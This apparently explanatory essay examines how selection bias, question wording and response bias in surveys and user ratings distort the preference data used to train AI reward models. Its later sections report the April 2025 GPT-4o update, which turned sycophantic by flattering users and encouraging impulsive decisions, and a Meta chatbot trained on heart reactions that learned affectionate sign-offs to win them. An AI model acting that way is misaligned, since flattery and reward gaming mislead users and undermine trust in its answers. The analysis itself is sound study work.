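A reward model trained on the survey data learns this bias. If people who prefer A are 1.5 times as likely to answer as people who prefer B, the odds of preferring A in the data are 1.5 times the true odds, and the Bradley–Terry score gap between A and B grows by ln(1.5), or 0.41. If 70% of people prefer A, 78% of respondents will, and the gap rises from 0.85 to 1.25. Collecting more comparisons in the same way does not remove this error.

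Researchers can't calculate ρ from the survey's own data, because everyone in the sample has R = 1 and there is nobody to compare them with. They need the true answer from another source, which is rarely available in public opinion research.

### The American vaccination surveys

During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared this official count with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had had a first dose.

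| Survey | Size | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invited a random sample of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texted or emailed a random sample of households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Used a probability panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

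The two big surveys greatly overestimated how many people had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos's uncertainty range included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Facebook's range was so narrow that it had essentially no chance of including the true figure, and in April the survey's effective sample size was below 10. With 250,000 responses from a population of 255 million adults, a correlation of about 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is enough to produce an error of 17 percentage points.

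Part of the cause was education. Only 21% of Facebook's respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults, and the survey didn't adjust for this. People with less education were less likely to have had the vaccine. But the Household Pulse did adjust for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and rural living, which neither survey took into account, contributed to the error.

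Bradley and colleagues also tested how much of the difference in accuracy between the Axios-Ipsos and Facebook surveys was due to weighting. When they adjusted one wave of Axios-Ipsos data for age and gender only, much as Facebook's survey did, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for Facebook's own estimate in the same period. Most of the Axios-Ipsos advantage therefore came from recruitment. The Ipsos panel recruits from nearly all home addresses and gives tablets and internet access to members who lack them. Small size alone did not make a survey accurate, since two of the three other modest-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure.

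*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found the same thing in India, where the international version of Facebook's survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was less accurate than a designed survey of 2,700.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the American Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination. But they say it was designed to show where and when things were changing, whereas Meng's identity measures only the error in an average. By early May the survey's ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's. A random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people, far more than 10, to rank the states as well that summer.

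Bradley and colleagues answer that the trend was wrong too, because the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, which exaggerated the speed of the campaign. Both sides are right about different uses. A biased survey can rank things correctly when the differences between them are much larger than the differences in bias. A developer might use one to find which of 50 topics draws the most complaints, but should be wary of its estimate of how many users are unhappy.

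### Unusual people or false answers?

Meng's identity assumes that people answer truthfully. If they don't, the correlation calculated from a benchmark reflects both who answered and how truthfully they answered. Pew's 2023 study shows how much this can matter. It compared three opt-in samples and three probability panels with high-quality government data on 25 subjects, such as smoking, military service and food stamps, and averaged the errors for each type of sample.

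| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, probability panels |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 2.6 points | 1.7 to 2.6 points |
| Aged 30 to 64 | 7.5 points | 1.7 to 2.6 points |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 to 3.8 points |
| White | 5.8 points | 1.7 to 2.6 points |
| Black | 7.2 points | 3.6 to 3.8 points |
| Hispanic | 10.8 points | 3.6 to 3.8 points |

Pew thinks it more likely that many young and Hispanic respondents in opt-in panels were lying than that the panels attract unusual young and Hispanic people. Its best evidence is a set of questions about four government benefits: food stamps, Social Security, unemployment pay and workers' compensation. Only 0.1% of American adults had received at least three of them in the previous year, but between 6% and 9% of respondents in the opt-in samples said they had. The figure reached 18% for those under 30 and 19% for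 Hispanic respondents. People who had received that many benefits would have to be at least 60 times as common in the samples as in the country for unusual recruitment to explain this.

Respondents who answer yes to everything would easily explain the larger errors among young and Hispanic adults. Pew asked 16 yes/no questions, and 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least ten, as did 19% of those who said they were Hispanic. In the probability panels, the averages for all adults and for these groups were 1% or 2%. One of the yes/no questions was whether the respondent was Hispanic, so anyone who always said yes was counted as Hispanic. Respondents gave their age by choosing a birth year from a menu with the most recent at the top, so a careless person would tend to be recorded as young. This may be why the over-65s looked so accurate, since claiming to be 70 took more scrolling. Some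 people may also lie on purpose, because they expect researchers to want young or Hispanic respondents.

Pew doesn't claim to have ruled out honest answers. But the pattern persisted in the November 2024 marketplace sample that Mercer analysed, where 7% of all respondents and 13% of those who said they were Hispanic answered yes to at least ten of 15 questions.

These false answers are especially harmful when developers most want to hear from particular groups. For *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), Pew repeated questions from an opt-in poll on its own probability panel. Among adults under 30, opposition to legal abortion was 48% in the opt-in poll and 23% on Pew's panel, and agreement that the Holocaust is a myth was 20% and 3%. A developer who trained a model on the preferences of the opt-in poll's "young adults" would have fitted it partly to people of unknown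 age who hadn't read the questions. Weighting, which makes some respondents count for more so that the sample matches the population, could make this worse. If a sample has too few young Hispanic people, weighting gives extra influence to everyone who claimed to be one.

Enns and Marshall argue that Pew's results don't apply to better opt-in methods, because two of its three opt-in samples came from marketplaces and all three used simple quotas. They work for Verasight, a company that runs both opt-in and probability-based surveys, while Pew runs a probability panel. They also argue that when only two or three people in 100 take part, inviting people at random does little to guarantee a representative sample. In one of Enns's studies, all 81 probability-based polls from before the 2020 election overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote, and on average they were less accurate than opt-in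 polls.

Their second argument is sound but incomplete. If 2.1% of people who prefer A and 1.9% of people who prefer B accept a random invitation, the survey is off by the same 2.5 points as before. But random invitations stop people from signing up for many surveys to collect the fees, and Pew blames such people for much of the error it found. Pew's study is good evidence against cheap marketplace samples and weaker evidence against carefully run opt-in panels.

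### Representative or attentive

A developer who can't afford a probability panel must choose among opt-in sources. Stagnaro and colleagues (2026), in *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, gave the same survey to 13,053 people from nine such sources. They scored each source on how closely its respondents resembled the population in demographics and attitudes, and on whether they answered attentively and honestly.

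Sources that used demographic quotas were more representative, even on traits the quotas didn't cover, but their respondents often answered less carefully. According to a summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website, the marketplace Lucid and a panel called Forthright came closest to the population, while Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect panel had some of the most careful respondents. About 70% of respondents on Lucid and Forthright used phones, compared with under 10% elsewhere, which may explain some of the carelessness. Mechanical Turk without any filtering did badly on almost everything.

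Developers can partly avoid the conflict between attentive and representative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues found that two attention checks near the start of a survey improved the quality of the answers without making the sample less representative. A developer could therefore start with a quota sample and screen out inattentive respondents, which is easier than correcting an attentive but unrepresentative sample afterwards.

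An experiment in the same survey shows why. Americans are more willing to spend money on "the poor" than on "welfare", though the two phrases refer to much the same thing. The researchers asked some respondents about one and some about the other. According to the summary, the difference appeared in all nine sources, and weighting recovered its average size even on Mechanical Turk. But the effect of the wording varied with party, race and age, and this variation showed up only in the more representative sources. Weighting didn't recover it in the others.

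This makes sense, because weighting only changes how much each person counts. If a sample contains 30 older Republicans who all enjoy online tasks, weighting can make them count as 150, but their answers will still be those of 30 people who enjoy online tasks. Some of them may not even be older Republicans. In the less representative sources, familiar patterns such as men's greater support for Trump did not appear, which hints that people had misreported who they were. A weighted opt-in sample may be good enough to train one model for everyone, but it is a poor basis for estimating how conservatives' preferences differ from liberals'.

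### Comparing responses with volunteers

There is a good argument that selection bias matters little for preference data, because developers want comparisons and opt-in samples have a good record in experiments. Coppock and McClellan (2019) repeated well-known experiments on Lucid and got results similar to those from national samples. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) ran 33 replications of 12 older experiments on quota samples during the first months of the pandemic. The effects generally went in the same direction as the original effects but were somewhat smaller, perhaps because more respondents weren't paying attention.

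Experiments can still work with a biased sample because some of the bias cancels out. If volunteers rate every response ten points higher than other people would, the difference between the ratings for responses A and B stays the same. Careless answers also do less damage in these comparisons. If 70% of people prefer A and a tenth of respondents click at random, about 68% of respondents will choose A, which understates the preference but still identifies the preferred response. Even Baker and colleagues, who advise against using volunteer panels to estimate what share of a population thinks something, accept that such panels suit some other purposes.

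The argument has a gap when applied to preference comparisons. In an experiment, researchers decide at random what each respondent sees, so it can't be related to who volunteered. A preference comparison measures the respondent's own taste, which may well be related to volunteering, even if the two options are shown in random order.

Selection bias matters more when people are closely divided. Suppose again that people who prefer A answer at a rate of 1.05% and people who prefer B at 0.95%. If 95% of the population prefers A, 95.5% of respondents will, which makes little difference. If 49% of the population prefers A, 51.5% of respondents will, so the survey result will show the wrong majority. Volunteers are therefore a reasonable source for judging whether a response is clear or rude, where most people agree, but a risky one for political or religious questions.

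Thompson and Pickett (2019) also object that selection can create relationships that don't exist in the population. Suppose people join a panel either because they like technology or because they need the money, and that liking technology and needing money are unrelated in the country as a whole. Panel members who don't need the money have mostly joined for the technology, so among members, richer people will seem keener on AI than poorer people. A developer who used the panel to adapt a chatbot to people's incomes would be responding to a pattern that recruitment created.

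### How much bias could a result survive?

A developer can easily work out how much selection bias would be needed to overturn a preference result, even though they can't calculate the actual bias. If a share p of respondents prefers A, the population could be evenly split only if people who prefer A were p / (1 − p) times as likely to answer as people who prefer B.

| Respondents who prefer A | Imbalance that would explain it away |
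|---|---|
| 52.5% | 1.1 times as likely to answer |
| 60% | 1.5 times |
| 70% | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 4 times |

Real imbalances can be large. Before weighting, people with postgraduate degrees made up 20% of Facebook's vaccination survey and 11% of American adults, while people with no more than a high school education made up 19% of the survey and 39% of adults. Postgraduates were therefore nearly four times as likely to be in the sample as people in the less educated group. Few preferences follow education closely enough for the whole imbalance to carry over to the results, so an 80% majority among volunteers is fairly likely to be a majority in the population too. A result of 52.5% from volunteers is almost no evidence of which response the population prefers, even with a million answers.

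To measure how unbalanced a sample is, the developer needs facts about the whole target population. A company that surveys its own users already has many of these, so it can compare respondents with non-respondents by country, subscription type and frequency of use, and calculate ρ for each. A survey of the general public can include a few questions from an official survey and compare the answers with the official results. These questions should cover traits that the quotas don't control, because the controlled traits will match regardless. Bradley and colleagues stress that a large gap on any of these questions proves that the sample is unrepresentative, but a close match doesn't prove that it is representative on anything else.

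The most direct check is to ask a small probability sample some of the same preference questions. With 400 respondents, the random error on a yes/no question is about 2.5 points, which is small enough to reveal a mistake like the one about young people and abortion. Meng recommends that researchers who combine a small probability sample with a large volunteer sample give the small one far more weight than its size would suggest. A developer who can pay for only a few hundred of these interviews should use them for contested questions and rely on volunteers for questions on which most people agree.

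## Collecting feedback from a product's own users

A company can survey its own users without recruiting a panel, because it already has a list of them and logs of what they did. It can also ask its question while the AI's response is still on the screen. But very few users answer. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) puts the average response rate for online surveys at 0.75%, and a survey inside LinkedIn's mobile app got about 0.6%. At such low rates, the results depend heavily on which users choose to answer.

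### Five ways to ask

| Instrument | How it works | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly triggered question | Software picks users or responses at random and shows one short question | Current users who don't mind the interruption |
| Thumbs button | It sits under every response, and users press it when they like | People with a reason to press it, often frequent users |
| Side-by-side choice | The product shows two responses to one prompt and asks which is better | Users willing to read both |
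| Emailed survey | The company writes to a sample of account holders | People who open the email, including some who have stopped using the product |
| Public voting site | Visitors compare models on a website built for the purpose | People interested enough in AI to visit |

Only the side-by-side choice and the voting site produce preference comparisons directly. Emailed surveys suit longer questionnaires, though Duan and colleagues say that fewer people usually answer them than answer questions inside the product.

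LMArena is the best-known voting site. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking with Bradley–Terry scores. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a brand. The site has the same weaknesses as any open survey link, and one enthusiast can vote many times. The prompts visitors write to test a chatbot may also differ from the ones they write when they need help. A developer can use the ranking to learn how its model does with these visitors, but should check any result against its own users before training on it.

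### Who presses the button

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited through social media, AI forums and Prolific, and screened the Prolific participants by whether they used chatbots and had given feedback.

Of the 526, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had rated a response after asking ChatGPT to regenerate it, and 29% had written a comment. More than half of those who used the thumbs buttons said they did so about half the times they used ChatGPT, or more often. The researchers sought out people who give feedback, so these figures don't describe ChatGPT users in general. On Meta's chatbot, by comparison, about one message in a thousand gets a heart reaction.

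The survey is more useful as a description of the people who respond. Over three-quarters of respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or data science. Daily users were more likely than others to press the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the survey dates from ChatGPT's first six months, but the results are consistent with the expectation that keen users with technical interests give more feedback.

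The 152 people who wrote comments mostly wanted to help AI development, describe a problem with their own use, or report a bug. Concern about social or ethical matters was the least common of the listed motives. A developer will therefore find little in the comments about whether users think the model is politically fair, and a lack of complaints doesn't mean that they do. Respondents who had given no feedback most often said they hadn't known they could.

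### When the score moves and opinion doesn't

Suppose a company has a chatbot with a million users, 80% of whom are satisfied, and asks every user whether they are satisfied. The table shows what the company would see at different response rates.

| Satisfied users who answer | Dissatisfied users who answer | Satisfied answers | Dissatisfied answers | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
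| 2% | 2% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 2% | 6% | 16,000 | 12,000 | 57% |
| 2% | 4% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 67% |
| 6% | 2% | 48,000 | 4,000 | 92% |

If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to answer, the survey's satisfaction score is 57%. If some of them then tire of the question and their response rate falls to 4%, the score rises to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind. The company could easily credit its latest update with the ten-point gain. Meng's identity implies that collecting 24,000 answers does not prevent this error, because satisfaction is correlated with responding.

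*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, reports that about 2% of users answered satisfaction surveys on a large Google recommendation service, and that people were more likely to respond the higher they rated an item. This resembles the last row of the table, where the company would overestimate its popularity. A chatbot's users could behave the same way, or the dissatisfied ones could answer more often, so the developer has to measure the direction of the bias.

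Randomised experiments don't remove the problem. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the old version of a product and others the new one. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that because answering is optional, the users who answer can still differ between the two groups. In a plausible case from Duan and colleagues, people who dislike change are more likely to answer a survey in the new version than in the old one. If 4% of dissatisfied users answer in the old version and 6% in the new, the new version will score ten points lower even if users like both equally.

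### Reaching the people who don't answer

The first protection is to choose at random who sees the question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a survey on a Meta video feed that could appear after any video, including one the user had skipped. A chatbot that asks only at the end of long conversations would miss everyone who gave up after the first reply.

Picking at random from each day's users overrepresents frequent users, which is a problem if the developer wants every user to count equally. With a 1% chance of selection each day, someone who uses the product one day a month has a 1% chance of being asked that month, while someone who uses it on 20 days has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰). Many companies also wait a while before surveying the same person again, which can shift the sample toward light users, because heavy users are picked more often and are then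 excluded during the wait.

LinkedIn sorted all its members at random into fixed groups and surveyed one group at a time. Everyone's turn comes equally often, however much they use the site, and no one gets two surveys close together. Users still have to open the app during their group's turn to see an in-app question, so very light users remain hard to reach.

The software should also record every time it shows the question, including when the user closes it. Without that record, nobody can calculate a response rate or compare those who answered with those who didn't. At LinkedIn, 0.96% of members who were actively looking for jobs answered, compared with 0.16% of other members. The job seekers' scores were also 22 points higher on the company's measure of loyalty, which runs from −100 to 100. After adjusting for job seeking and activity on the site, Duan and colleagues lowered the American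 score by about 6.5 points. They say they don't know how much bias remained and would have to reach the people who hadn't responded to find out.

A company can do this by following up a random subsample of refusers. Their formula shows what it needs to learn, where r is the response rate:

true average − respondents' average = (1 − r) × (non-respondents' average − respondents' average)

In the example where the survey result is 57%, 28,000 users answered and 972,000 didn't. The company picks 1,000 of the 972,000 at random and tries much harder to get an answer, perhaps with a shorter question, a phone call or a month's free subscription. If all of them reply, about 81% will say they are satisfied. The correction is then 0.972 × (80.7 − 57.1), or nearly 23 points, which brings the estimate back to 80%. The random error is just over one point, so the 1,000 follow-up answers give a more accurate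 estimate than the original 28,000.

In practice, some of the 1,000 will refuse again, and they may differ from those who answer. The reward could also make people's answers more generous. But if the follow-up gets answers from 60% of the 1,000, the estimate will represent most of the population instead of 2.8%. A company could afford this a few times a year for its most important questions.

A cheaper method is to predict who will answer. The Google researchers trained one model to predict both how satisfied a user would be with an item and how likely that user was to answer a survey about it. In training, they weighted each satisfaction answer by 1 divided by the predicted chance of a response. In the example, each satisfied answer would count for 50 people (1/0.02) and each dissatisfied answer for about 17 (1/0.06), which again gives 800,000 satisfied and 200,000 dissatisfied users.

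In a live test, unsatisfying experiences fell overall, especially among people who rarely answer surveys, but rose slightly among those who answer most often. *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach to surveys in TikTok's video feed. The model's chance of ranking a disliked video as more likely to be disliked than another video rose from 71% to 85.5% in the quarter of cases where it predicted that a survey answer was least likely.

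That is a large gain, but Yu and colleagues could test it only on people who had answered. The method also assumes that the reasons people respond show up in the logs. If satisfied and dissatisfied users look identical there, the model will give all of them a 2.8% chance of answering and every answer the same weight, so the result will still be 57%. If dissatisfied users tend to rephrase their prompts or leave early, the model can use that to correct part of the error. A follow-up sample doesn't depend on such differences in the logs, so a developer would do well to run one at least once to test the model.

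### Predicting everyone's answer

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees next, have relied on small surveys for years. Their developers had found that clicks and viewing time are poor measures of what people value. YouTube explains that it added viewing time to its recommendations in 2012, because people often clicked on a video and then found it wasn't what they wanted. But people also regret some of the time they spend watching, so the company began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. Since few people answer, it uses the ratings in roughly the following way:

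1. It asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched.
2. It trains a model to predict the ratings from other information about viewers and videos.
3. It uses the model to predict how everyone else would have answered.
4. It combines the predictions with clicks, viewing time, likes and other signals to choose recommendations.
5. It keeps some real ratings out of the training data and checks the predictions against them.

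*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares over two million survey answers from users of a Google system with how much of each item the person had finished. People who gave higher ratings had usually finished more, but people who had finished the same share of an item often gave very different ratings. The item's identity predicted the rating better than the time the person had spent on it.

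The researchers then changed what the recommender was trained to maximise. If the satisfaction model predicted a probability of about 75% or higher that the user would be satisfied, the system multiplied the usual engagement reward by that probability. Otherwise the reward was zero, however long the user would have watched. Over more than a month of live testing, five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%, and dismissals fell by 3.03%. Likes and dislikes improved too, although neither had been part of the satisfaction model.

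Surveying a product's users can show how badly a company has misjudged what they want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly selected Facebook users how well a video matched their interests. Users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's older rules for detecting interests. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million people, using the model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%.

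The wording of the question also matters. Bakhshi and colleagues tested three questions, each on a separate sample of 58,000 to 77,000 people in 18 countries: whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to come back for more like it. When they used logs alone to predict who would return the next day, they were right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about coming back raised this to 83%, while the other two answers made no significant difference. The answer about coming back overlapped little with likes, shares and other engagement.

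These two results are in some tension, since Meta says the question about interests also improved retention once it used the answers to rank videos. One person's answer may predict little about whether they return tomorrow, even if a model trained on thousands of answers picks better videos. The question about coming back had a small effect in a 14-day live test, where sessions per user rose by 0.03% and reports of bad content fell by 1.36%. A person can also expect to return to something they wish they used less, so the question measures what the company wants to know, which is only partly what the user would want it to maximise.

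Several teams have applied the idea to systems that answer questions. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a bot that asked users whether it had solved their problem. Most didn't reply, so the developers predicted the missing answers from users' clicks. Training on these predictions worked better than training on the outcome the developers really cared about, which was too rare. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) pairs users' behaviour with their satisfaction scores for the AI-written summaries that search engines show above search results.

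But errors in a satisfaction model that are tolerable in a recommender can grow when the model is used to train a chatbot. A recommender chooses among existing videos, so if its satisfaction model overrates some kind of video, it can only show more of them. A chatbot writes its own responses, and training can push it towards whatever text the satisfaction model overrates, even text that no one would have written otherwise. YouTube also warns that satisfaction doesn't indicate accuracy, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It uses trained evaluators to judge news and information.

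### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

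OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already trained its models with several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent information. Each change had looked helpful when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them.

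The checks before release failed in different ways:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy.

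OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the good numbers. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check because of what it measured as well as its size. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up will tend to do well on these whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. The expert testers, whose judgement didn't depend on whether users liked the response at the time, were the only ones to raise a concern before the release.

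OpenAI said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known faults. It planned an early trial for volunteers too, which may catch some problems sooner, but the volunteers will probably be keen users, much like the people who already press the thumbs buttons.

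OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs button can't measure long-term satisfaction because people press it within moments of reading a response. A developer would need to survey a random sample of users days or weeks later and ask, for example, whether they took the advice and how it turned out.

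### Training on ratings, with and without safeguards

The ChatGPT episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The researchers worked on Meta's chatbot, where users can hold down on a message and add a heart, which the paper calls a love reaction. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a love reaction. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this reward. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

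| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Effect on other scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small drop in helpfulness, some drop in safety |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger drop in helpfulness, similar drop in safety |

The most visible change was a more bubbly tone. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for the reward, the model learned to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", since users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The reward model also gave low scores to proper refusals, because few people like being refused. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

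Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, the same reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts users gave. A developer can therefore use such a model to predict how users will react to a new version, provided that version wasn't trained on the same signal. Even then, a high score mostly reflects a positive tone, and Han and colleagues advise combining it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

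Meta's later work on chatbots that play characters made less use of ratings. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried predicting five things users do, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down, hearts and whether they carry on talking. They found the data noisy even after heavy filtering, and took their main reward from comparisons by trained annotators instead. They used only two of the predictions, thumbs-up and carrying on talking, to help choose responses for the training data. Their goal was to increase engagement, for which user signals should be most useful, and seven of the eight versions they released increased it. They leave open the question of how to use such signals directly in reinforcement learning.

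Users also give feedback in their replies to a chatbot, for instance by writing "that's not what I asked". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such replies in two public collections of chatbot conversations and trained models on what users said was wrong. This improved answers to short questions written for a benchmark, but not to longer and more complex ones. A complaint shows that a response failed, and often why, but the user rarely supplies a better one. Developers may get more from these complaints by using them to choose which prompts to show labellers or survey respondents.

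## Writing the questions and choosing the responses to compare

The wording of a question and the choice of responses shown with it can each change a survey's result by several percentage points.

People often have no settled opinion on matters such as how a chatbot should turn down a request, so they form one when asked, using whatever is on the screen. Eckman and colleagues therefore regard opinion questions as especially sensitive to wording, layout and earlier questions. In a standard example given in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette adverts on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. A developer may likewise get different results from asking whether a chatbot should "refuse" something and asking whether it should be "allowed to answer".

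### How people arrive at an answer

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps. A respondent understands the question, recalls what is relevant, forms a judgement, and reports it by picking an option. People sometimes skip a step or return to an earlier one, for example when the options change their idea of what the question means.

| Step | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
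| Understand | People misread the question or ignore the instructions | Use plain words, ask about one thing, and put definitions in the question |
| Recall | People forget, or remember only the latest case | Ask about one recent conversation and show it if possible |
| Judge | People agree by habit or settle for the first acceptable answer | Offer two opposing positions, keep the survey short, and ask one question per screen |
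| Judge | People favour the first, longer or more flattering response | Randomise the order, match the lengths, and ask about quality separately |
| Report | People give the respectable answer, or no option fits | Ask for a choice instead of an attitude, and add "no difference" and "neither" |

Respondents tend not to read instructions, and they rarely click on a definition, especially when they think they already know the word. Eckman and colleagues point out that InstructGPT's labelling screen put extra information for three of its questions behind links or pop-ups. They recommend language that a 13-year-old could follow.

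A question can also be easy to read without specifying what makes a response good. PRISM's researchers deliberately left this undefined. A developer who wants people to judge a particular quality has to name it. *From Feelings to Metrics*, a 2026 study of how people informally test language models, asked which response better suited a described user and told its annotators that correctness was not the criterion. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), changing only the question altered how closely people's choices fitted an assumed model of preference, though the effect was significant only in some settings.

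Answers depend heavily on memory when a survey asks how often a chatbot gave bad advice in the past year, but hardly at all when people compare two responses on the screen. Examples in the question can help people remember, but if the examples are all common ones, people tend to leave out rarer cases. Someone who reads "bad advice, such as a failed recipe" may not think of bad advice about a letter to their landlord.

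When judging the options, many people take the first answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Eye-tracking studies have found that respondents don't read every option in a "tick all that apply" list, and shortcuts become more common as a survey gets longer. A separate yes/no question for each item makes people consider each one, but some people say yes to everything. Preference comparisons avoid this problem because neither response means "yes". A developer can also avoid it in policy questions by asking, for example, whether a chatbot should give its own view on abortion or set out the main views without choosing, instead of asking whether people agree that it should stay neutral.

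Questions about attitudes make it hardest to rule out that people are giving the answer they think is respectable. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had rewritten, especially for clarity and excitement, although a subgroup had generally expressed negative attitudes to AI writing. That subgroup may have given the answer they thought proper, or they may have sincerely disliked AI writing in general but liked these texts. Either way, a developer who had asked only about attitudes would have predicted their choices wrongly.

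### First, longer and more flattering

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, but a tenth of respondents click on whichever comes first. A gets 64% of the choices if it always comes first and 54% if it always comes second. With a random order it gets 59%, which slightly understates the preference but no longer depends on the layout.

Researchers also need to randomise the order of the prompts, because a very rude response can make the next one look polite, and because people tire. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which labellers flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive as the session went on. Random order doesn't prevent these effects, but it keeps them from always falling on the same prompts.

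Length is harder to deal with because a longer response may really be better. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges chose it in 64.9%. The gap grew to 9.1 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, so replacing respondents with an AI judge could make a length bias worse.

The simplest control is to ask the models for responses of similar length, as PRISM did with its 50-word limit. Another is to add length to the Bradley–Terry formula when analysing the answers:

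P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + c × (length_A − length_B))

In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%, so c is ln(1.57), or 0.45, per 100 characters. Suppose response A is 100 characters longer than B and 60% of people choose it. The total gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Subtracting 0.45 for length leaves −0.05, so at equal lengths only about 49% would choose A. This correction can go too far, because the extra 100 characters may contain the part people needed. Matching lengths beforehand avoids having to guess how much to subtract.

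Neither method helps with flattery, which also raised ratings in PRISM-X. Researchers can add a question that flattery should affect less, such as whether the response pointed out any problems with the user's plan. They can also show the conversation to someone else, who isn't the one being flattered but may not know what the user needed.

### Letting people say there is no difference

If a survey offers only A and B, people who can't tell them apart have to pick one anyway. Suppose 36% of respondents prefer A, 24% prefer B, and 40% see no difference. If the people who see no difference split evenly, A gets 56% of the choices, and the gap between the two scores, measured in log-odds, is 0.24. If they can opt out, A wins 60% of the remaining comparisons, and the gap is 0.41. In the worst case, B is longer and everyone without a preference chooses it for that reason, so B wins 64% to 36% even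 though more people prefer A.

Survey researchers have long disagreed about "don't know" options, because they give people an easy way to avoid thinking. The little evidence from labelling is reassuring. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, half of the labellers had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall pattern of labels didn't change. In another study, the kinds of text that labellers more often marked as uncertain were also difficult for the trained model.

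Many preference surveys discourage ties. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) told annotators to use a tie "very, very rarely". In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators could call two tutoring dialogues equal only when absolutely necessary, and the first five annotators in its results each did so for at most two of 30 pairs on any question. These low counts show that people follow instructions, but they are weak evidence of how often annotators had no preference.

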